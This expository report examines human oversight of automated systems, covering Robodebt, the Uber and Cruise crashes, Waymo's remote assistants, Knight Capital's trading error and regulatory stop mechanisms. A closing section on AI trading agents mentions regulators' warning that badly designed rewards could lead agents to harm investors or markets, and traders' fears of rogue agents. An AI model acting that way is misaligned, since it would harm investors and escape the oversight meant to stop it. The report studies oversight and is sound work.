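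Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's income figures cover the whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared those figures with what people had reported and asked them to explain any difference. If they didn't respond, or couldn't supply detailed pay records, the system divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

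Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage but can be badly wrong for anyone else. Take a simplified benefit of $600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and claims the full $600 each time. She then works for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each and claims nothing. She owes nothing, but her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income her benefit would have been 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $175, so the system calculates an overpayment of $425 for each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work and bills her 13 × 425 = $5,525.

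Compliance officers used to look into such differences themselves and could require employers to hand over pay records. They had sometimes used averaging, but on a much smaller scale. Automation removed most of this work, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Recipients now had to find the errors, and some had to track down payslips several years old from employers that no longer existed. But the law required the government, not recipients, to establish whether a debt existed, and an average could not establish what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

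When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. Two mothers later told a royal commission about sons who had killed themselves while facing such debts.

### Nearly five years of warnings

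The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the underlying law. Their ministers and senior officials had the authority and the practical means to stop it, and repeated reasons to do so.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the law | The proposal went to cabinet in 2015 with a statement that it needed no new legislation |
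| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled against a debt based on averaging | Human Services did not appeal, and kept the scheme running |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice found averaging unlawful | Social Services left the advice as a draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found the same | The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November |

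Carney could cancel an individual debt but could not stop the system that had produced it. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so the department could lose a case without other recipients finding out. An appeal would have risked a public ruling that bound the department in every similar case. Similarly, after Madeleine Masterton brought the first test case in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide.

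Deanna Amato's case was harder for the government to end because it had already taken her tax refund to pay the alleged debt. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that the demand was invalid because averaged income could not show that she owed the money. Eight days earlier the government had announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone, but it did not promise refunds on 470,000 earlier debts until May 2020.

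The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme crude and cruel, "neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, did nothing of substance when faced with information about the scheme's illegality. The commission considered the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm.

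Robodebt doesn't fit Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone very well, because the scheme had removed most of the officers who might have taken the blame. For years, recipients bore the consequences instead. Those in charge were held accountable only after the commission used its powers to obtain internal documents and question ministers under oath.

Penalties have been modest compared with the findings. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had together breached the code of conduct 97 times. It could not sanction those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred, then reversed that decision in February 2025. The public has paid most of the cost. The 2021 settlement included A$112 million in compensation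 on top of refunds and cancelled debts, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### Whether a human reviewer would have helped

Many governments have written laws to keep officers involved in automated decisions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection.

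A rule against "solely" automated decisions gives an organisation a reason to add a person who approves everything. A right to human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and the review comes after the harm. People who received Robodebt notices were in much the same position.

Discretion is an unreliable safeguard because people often accept bad advice from an algorithm and reject good advice. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain people whose scores favored release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court nevertheless relied on judges' discretion when it allowed COMPAS risk scores in sentencing.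 Requiring "meaningful" review does not solve the problem, because explanations can increase trust in an algorithm even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

Green's second complaint is about blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief all faulted the investigators. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators did a poor job, but they were not the ones who chose to give the police a tool with that error rate.

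Defenders of human review can reply that much of this evidence concerns people who have little to go on except the algorithm's output. A compliance officer who obtained payslips from the employer would have had independent evidence that the woman in the example earned nothing while she was on benefits. Green acknowledges that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors in an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and that people in some experiments did better after first making a preliminary judgment themselves. Review can also serve purposes other than accuracy. A reviewer who catches few mistakes may still give people reasons and treat them with dignity, two of the roles that Crootof and colleagues list.

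This reply is persuasive where reviewers have the time and means to investigate for themselves, but much less so for a loan officer with a queue of applicants and a score calculated by a secret method. It also doesn't explain how to tell which kind of reviewer an agency has, a question Green's proposal addresses.

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it for high-stakes decisions. They would first have to show that the use is acceptable, that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual judgment, and that the algorithm is accurate and open to inspection. If they plan to have people oversee it, they would have to test whether people can do so, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the job, and keep monitoring overrides after launch. Agencies would also have to publish the justification, and an elected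 body or a public consultation would have to approve it before they could use the algorithm.

Such tests would be slow and expensive, and they might keep out algorithms that would do better than biased or careless officials. Robodebt also suggests that a written justification is a weaker safeguard than public review. The scheme's justification to cabinet included the incorrect claim that no change in the law was necessary. Public review would have let welfare lawyers read that claim in 2015, before the first demand went out.

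## Self-driving cars: safety driver, remote assistant and regulator

Companies testing self-driving cars put a safety driver in the front seat, who can take over at any moment by braking or steering. The safety driver may have two or three seconds to act, whereas the officials who could have stopped Robodebt had nearly five years. Driverless taxi services have removed the safety driver and employ remote assistants who each help dozens of cars. The power to take a whole fleet off the road belongs to the company and the public agencies that license it.

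### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was doing all the driving, on a route that Uber had mapped. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber's procedures told drivers to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

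The times below come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency. The board used the car's data and footage from a camera pointed at the driver.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did | What the driver did |
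|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | Drove at 44 mph | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Kept going | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | Kept going | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Kept going | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, at first standing still, then moving along the next lane | Kept going | Still looking down |
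| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Held off braking for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | No change | Travelling at 39 mph | Turned the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

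The sensors worked, and the software tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds, but it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before it hit her. It based its predictions partly on an object's earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. After each new label, it therefore treated Herzberg as a stationary object that had just appeared. The software also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never labelled her a pedestrian.

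Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over, but it didn't warn the driver that it was waiting. It would then brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

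The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brakes, which were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system switched on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But after the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available alongside its own software, so the conflict could be resolved.

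The timing condition for supervision is much harder to meet in a car than in an insurer's office. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. At 45 mph, or roughly 20 metres per second, it would have needed 20² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 22 metres to stop, which it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. If the driver took 1.5 seconds to react, she would have had to recognise the danger at least 2.6 seconds before the impact to stop in time.

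The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Even if the software had warned Vasquez the moment it identified an emergency, she could not have stopped the car, so her only chance was to see Herzberg herself. The radar detected Herzberg three seconds before that 2.6-second deadline, the street was lit, and investigators who visited at the same hour could see considerably further than the dashcam video suggests. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

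### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Uber said the driver, not the system, was supposed to intervene, KQED reported. A prosecutor decided not to charge the company criminally, according to Fox News' *Dashcam catches the moment self-driving Uber hits pedestrian*. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the driver, for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

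There is a good case for holding Vasquez responsible. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, and she glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. The phone was streaming a television show, which WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* identifies as *The Voice*. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information from Uber's software, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes. She could have seen the danger by looking through the windscreen and taken control instantly, whereas the captain of the USS John S. McCain had to rely on a control system with hidden faults.

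But Uber had given Vasquez a job that people do badly. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and the NTSB describes long spells of distraction as a typical effect of such work. Uber had once put two people in each car and then removed one, which left the other with more to do and nobody to notice if their attention drifted. The company could have reviewed the camera footage of its drivers but rarely did. Nobody had reprimanded Vasquez, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

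The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time, neither of which required new technology.

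"Moral crumple zone" therefore describes Vasquez's punishment better than her part in the crash. She had far more control than Elish's definition allows for, and she failed to use it. Yet Uber had decided to rely on a single bored person for emergency braking, and she was the only one punished under criminal law. Uber closed its Arizona operation two months after the crash, eliminating about 300 jobs, according to KQED, many of them held by other safety drivers.

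The crash also fits a pattern in the incidents that Perez analysed. Where someone could have stopped a system from causing physical harm but nobody did, the missing element was mostly technical. Vasquez had the authority to stop the car, but the car's own means of stopping were switched off, delayed or too weak.

### The Cruise crash: stopping, then moving again

Arizona had no process for checking a company's safety plans before it tested on public roads. California required permits, but in 2023 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could enforce them only by suspending or revoking them. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes how this limited the DMV's response to problems with Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In August 2023 another state agency, the Public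 Utilities Commission, allowed Cruise to run driverless taxis in San Francisco around the clock. Within days Cruise cars had frozen at intersections, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine. The DMV had no power to order anything milder than a suspension, but it persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car with nobody at the wheel. The car hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet underneath it. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and its normal response was to pull out of traffic.

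California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. After most minor collisions, the side of the road is a safer place to stop than the middle of a traffic lane. In this case, the car was already as safe as it could be, and pulling over to reduce the risk made the injuries worse. The right choice depended on whether someone was under the car, and the software had failed to detect the person there.

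Ordering cars to stay put after every collision would not have solved the problem, because it would leave them standing in fast traffic after minor bumps. A remote worker could hardly have helped either, because even at low speed a car covers 20 feet in a few seconds, too little time to look at the cameras, understand the scene and send a command.

The DMV accused Cruise of misrepresenting the crash by showing officials a video that stopped before the dragging began. Cruise denied this. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full recording, that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and that nobody from Cruise had told them about the dragging. On either account, the agency with the authority to stop the cars did not learn the most important fact about the crash from Cruise.

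The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. Cruise never got them back, and General Motors eventually gave up on the robotaxi service. In 2024 Cruise also admitted sending federal regulators a false report that omitted the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise suffered much heavier consequences than Uber had, largely because of what it told the authorities after the crash.

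### What remote assistants can do

Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, carries passengers with no one in the driver's seat. When a situation is ambiguous, the car's software sends a request to a remote assistant, who might confirm that a junction is clear. California distinguishes remote assistants, who can give a car information, advice or a new goal, from remote drivers, who steer, brake or accelerate in real time.

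Waymo says its remote staff only assist. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports one small exception: some American staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a traffic lane. The company says it has never used this outside training. Tesla gives its remote staff more control, letting them drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven companies.

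Distance is one reason not to let remote assistants drive the cars. Data takes an average of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and an assistant in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the assistant is abroad. A car travelling at 45 mph covers five metres before its data reaches an assistant abroad. The car therefore has to handle emergencies by itself, while the assistant settles questions that can wait, usually when the car is stationary.

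In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo (2026). That is about one for every 43 cars, though the cars may not all be on the road at once. Half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a specially trained team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing.

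Forty-three cars could be a light load or an impossible one, depending on whether each needs help once a day or every few minutes. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their assistants intervene. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the staffing is adequate, and it is hard for them to assess the companies' claims about how well the cars drive themselves.

The companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. NTSB investigators found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant, so both the assistant and the software's ability to reject bad advice failed as safeguards. Waymo also bears responsibility, because it chose the procedure, trained the assistant and designed software that acted on the assistant's answer.

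Markey also objects that Waymo's overseas assistants need only a local driving licence, and has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the industry. Knowledge of American traffic law would matter to someone judging whether a car may pass a school bus, but the report does not establish where the assistant in that case was or what licence they held.

### When every car asks at once

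A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo (2026) told the Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Waymo had programmed the cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and this worked for several hours. But the cars sometimes sent requests to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and at about 5 pm the number of these requests rose far above normal. Cars waited at junctions for answers while traffic built up around them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

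A rough calculation shows how a ratio of assistants to cars that works on ordinary days can fail so suddenly. Suppose 70 assistants serve 3,000 cars and each request takes half a minute to answer. The assistants can answer 140 requests a minute, and if each car asks for help once an hour, they receive 50. Now suppose that in a blackout 800 of the cars each ask every four minutes. Those cars send 200 requests a minute, the other 2,200 send about 37, and the backlog at first grows by almost 100 a minute. In human-driven taxis, each car would have had its own driver to assess the junction.

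By the commission's definition, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that needed outside help, though Waymo says ordinary congestion or other drivers caused some of them. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says someone had to come and move the car in at least 63 cases. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops as cars.

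SFCTA found that at least three badly placed cars had obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally.

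The danger here came from cars that had stopped, rather than from a car that kept moving as in Tempe, so ordering the fleet to halt would have made things worse. Waymo needed to get its cars out of the road, which took longer than deciding to suspend the service. According to Smart Cities Dive, the company directed the fleet to pull over and park so that it could bring the cars back to depots in waves.

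Smith, a law professor who has long written about automated driving, thinks the episode exposes a gap in the industry's definition of a safe state. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that a car has not reached a safe state if it simply pauses in a live lane, in a way no human driver would. Smith says such a car arguably belongs in a lower class of automation that relies on a person to take over. California's definition is open to the same criticism, because it requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash but does not mention fire engines that need to get past.

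Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power failure and the number of dead signals. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the gridlock looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. The timing supports his view, since signals had been failing since noon and the cars had handled them reasonably well until the people answering their requests fell behind. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell cars that they are in a blackout, so that they send fewer requests.

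Those changes deal with a power cut in which phone networks still work. Smith points out that if wireless links had failed too, the cars could not have received any help. Koopman makes a similar point in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), arguing that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. That is a reasonable demand in San Francisco. Waymo told the commission that the episode raised no safety issue that the new rules needed to address.

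### What California now requires

California passed a law in 2024 to give emergency crews more authority over driverless cars, and the DMV adopted the regulations on 28 April 2026. Since July, companies have had to answer emergency-line calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. Crews must also be able to talk to remote staff through the car. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that crews must have access to manual override systems and that local emergency officials can declare an area off limits. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

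These powers fill an obvious gap, since on 20 December the firefighters could see which car was in the way but had to wait for someone who couldn't see it. But most of the powers still work through the company. It can answer within 30 seconds only if it has enough staff on the worst night of the year, and an order to clear an area is of little use if the cars are stuck behind one another.

The regulations also require remote assistants to be able to immobilise a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency crews. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements for remote staff to commercial services as to tests. Assistants need a valid driving licence, but the DMV has confirmed that a foreign one is acceptable, so Waymo can keep its staff in the Philippines.

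Police in California can now act against a driverless car that breaks a traffic law. Under the rules described in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, which took effect on 1 July, an officer issues a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer. This puts the responsibility on the company, since there is no driver to cite. The sanction is weak, however, because the rules attach no specific penalty to a notice, whereas a human driver who collects enough tickets pays fines and loses their licence.

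The DMV also relies on the company to forward the notice. The officer leaves it with the car's registration papers, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so a company that failed to forward a notice might go undetected. This risk is surprising after the dispute over Cruise's video.

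The DMV can now order a company to run fewer cars, limit them to certain areas, hours or weather, or keep a person on board. Previously, it had to choose between a full suspension and a request. For testing permits, it must normally give 15 days' notice before a suspension, but it can restrict or suspend a permit at once if it finds an imminent hazard. A restriction remains until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. With these powers, the DMV could have ordered the cut in Cruise's fleet that it had to negotiate in August 2023.

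To use them well, it needs to know when cars are getting stuck. Companies must now report every "vehicle immobilization" each month, but the definition covers only cars in a live lane that someone has to retrieve or drive away. Of the 1,593 long stops on 20 December, it would have covered at most the 60 or so that ended in a retrieval. A car that blocked an ambulance for 40 minutes and then drove off by itself would not count. The Public Utilities Commission collects data on all stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo maintains that its quarterly figures are confidential and released the blackout figures voluntarily.

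## Automated trading: stops at the firm, the broker and the exchange

California's regulators mostly have to rely on Waymo to stop or move a Waymo car, but an order to buy shares may pass through several organisations before it becomes a trade, and each can refuse it. Financial regulators have written detailed rules about who must be able to stop trading software, how quickly, and what happens to orders it has already sent.

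Trading firms can use software to decide what to buy or sell (investment algorithms) or to carry out the decision (execution algorithms), often by splitting a large order into small ones and choosing when to send each. Traders used to do both jobs themselves, and many now supervise the software instead. Under EU law, trading is algorithmic if a computer sets any detail of an order beyond the venue it goes to. It still counts as algorithmic if a trader approves every order, according to guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A trading firm therefore cannot avoid these rules by adding a human reviewer, unlike a bank, which may avoid the GDPR's limits on automated decisions that way.

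### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had traded the full amount. The account below follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US market regulator.

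In late July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a setting that had once turned on Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software, so Power Peg could still start but would no longer stop when the parent order was filled. Knight did not test Power Peg again after the move.

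SMARS ran on eight servers. A technician copied the new code to seven of them and missed the eighth, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a colleague to check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 small customer orders. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. These positions eventually cost it more than $460 million.

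Senior staff saw the problem at the opening. Positions were building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Its monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and lagged when trading was heavy. At an even pace, the positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second ($6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds) and passed the limit in less than a second.

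The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they returned the seven working servers to the previous version of the code, which is often a sensible response to a bad update. That version contained Power Peg, so those servers began sending unwanted orders too. Knight could presumably have disconnected SMARS from the market much sooner, though some customers' orders would have gone unfilled, but it had no procedure for deciding when to do so. Under the timing condition for supervision, most of the 45 minutes counts as time spent deciding, since Knight noticed the problem almost immediately.

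The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving SMARS, no company-wide capital limit that could block orders, and no adequate procedures for installing code or responding to incidents. A simple second check of the servers could have prevented the episode. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it accidentally traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, but it corrected only that problem.

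Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), the case was its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss. The SEC charged the company without naming the technician, and attributed the missed server to a failure of Knight's procedures. In the Uber case, by contrast, the only person convicted was the one in the driver's seat.

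### Five ways to stop an order

Knight was its own broker, so no other company checked its orders between SMARS and the exchanges. A trading firm that uses an outside broker has that additional check.

| Stop | Who holds it | What triggers it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on orders | The trading firm | An order outside a preset price, size or rate | Errors that stay within the limits |
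| Broker's controls | The broker that gives the firm access to the market | Orders that exceed the client's credit limit or look wrong | What the client does through other brokers |
| Kill functionality | The trading firm | A decision that there is an emergency | Trades already made |
| Suspension and cancellation | The exchange | Disorderly trading or a plainly wrong price | Mistaken trades at plausible prices |
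| Market-wide circuit breaker | The exchanges, under common rules | A large fall in a share index | Every existing position, and the cause of the fall |

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) requires trading firms to automatically block orders whose price, value or size is outside set limits. Firms must also cap the number of messages they send and the number of times an algorithm can repeat the same strategy. When an algorithm reaches the cap on repeats, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on.

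ESMA adds that size limits should cover parent orders as well as child orders, because a huge order can pass a limit on child orders if it is split into small pieces. Limits on both would still not have caught Knight's error, because the parent orders were small and the problem was that there were far too many child orders. A cap on repetition might well have caught it. So might a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which the SEC gave as an example of what Knight lacked.

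Firms must also have alerts that go off within five seconds. During the incident, Knight averaged about 7,400 trades and $12 million in new positions every five seconds. An alert could have helped staff end the incident within minutes, but only an automatic limit could have kept it small.

Limits can be "hard blocks", which traders cannot override, or "soft blocks", which warn them and let them continue. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London office who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up containing hundreds of soft-block warnings, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. Share prices fell sharply in several countries, and British regulators later fined Citigroup £61.6 million. ESMA, which reviewed firms' controls after that crash, now requires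 hard blocks and only recommends soft ones. A firm can still let a blocked order through in exceptional cases, if its risk managers check the order and a designated person authorises it.

The broker's duty exists because many trading firms reach an exchange through a broker's connection. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced it in the United States as Rule 15c3-5. The broker must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset credit or capital limits, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. EU law similarly requires a client's orders to pass through limits that only the broker can change, regardless of any limits the client has set for itself, and the broker must be able to cut the client off. Brokers earn money from their clients' trading, so they are not entirely neutral, but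 they can also lose money if a client cannot pay, so they have a reason to take the limits seriously.

"Kill functionality" is only the ability to cancel immediately any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders, on every exchange it uses. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision must be enough to do this, though it need not be a single button. Compliance staff must be able to use it themselves or be in contact at all times with someone who can. At Knight, cancelling the waiting orders would have left the positions in place, and SMARS would have kept sending new orders unless someone shut it down as well.

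The EU rules also require firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and to plan for the positions it leaves behind. For example, an algorithm might buy shares and then sell a matching futures contract to protect the firm against a fall in price. If someone halts it between the two steps, the firm owns the shares without the protection and may need to make one more trade to reach a safe state.

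Exchanges can act when a firm does not. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have policies for suspending a member's access and for cancelling orders and completed trades. Exchanges cancel completed trades sparingly because the other party may have traded in good faith. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, exchanges cancelled only trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before the crash. After Knight's error, they cancelled trades in six of the 154 stocks, where prices had moved at least 30% from the opening, and Knight had to keep the rest of its trades.

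The last stop covers the whole market. In the United States, all share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two pauses do not apply after 3:25 pm. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Knight's orders distorted the prices of individual stocks but did not move the index close to any of these thresholds.

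### Whether halts calm a market

A five-second pause seems to have helped in the flash crash. The futures exchange's software automatically stopped trading in the main S&P 500 contract, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. The market-wide breaker was first tested under its present thresholds in March 2020, when it halted trading four times in eight trading days. On one of those days, 16 March, the index still closed 12% down. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without the halts.

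China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute pause when share prices fell 5% and a closure for the day when they fell 7%. Falling prices triggered both on the first day of trading. Three days later the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities abandoned the scheme that night. Critics blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who fear being trapped by a halt rush to sell before it, which pushes prices towards the threshold.

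*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows mathematically how this can happen. In its model, a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach the trigger. The model does not establish how large the effect is in practice, and there were other reasons for Chinese share prices to fall. But China's thresholds for the pause and the closure were only two percentage points apart, much closer than the American ones, so anyone still holding shares after the pause had a strong reason to sell quickly.

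Halts on individual securities can also disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 halts in the United States, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade as a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With so many securities halted, they could not do this safely. Many withdrew, and some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held.

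### Machine learning and trading agents

European regulators have so far applied existing trading rules to AI. ESMA notes that AI-based trading does not currently count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so most of the requirements come from those trading rules. In a non-binding briefing, ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after retraining it, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. Firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. A firm that uses an outside provider's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the provider's consent or help. This would give the deployer both the authority and the capacity to stop the algorithm, which the insurer in the opening example did not have.

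FINRA, which supervises American brokers, included a new section on generative AI in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), FINRA tells firms considering AI agents to think about limits on what the agents can do, records of their actions and procedures for human oversight. It also warns that badly designed rewards could lead agents to make decisions that harm investors or markets.

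The Bank of England has gone further in questioning whether existing rules are enough. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor, said in the speech *Agents of change* that the rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026) reported this as a possible change of course for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

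According to Breeden, trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. Traders, who have jobs to protect, expect the change to take longer. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that they cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

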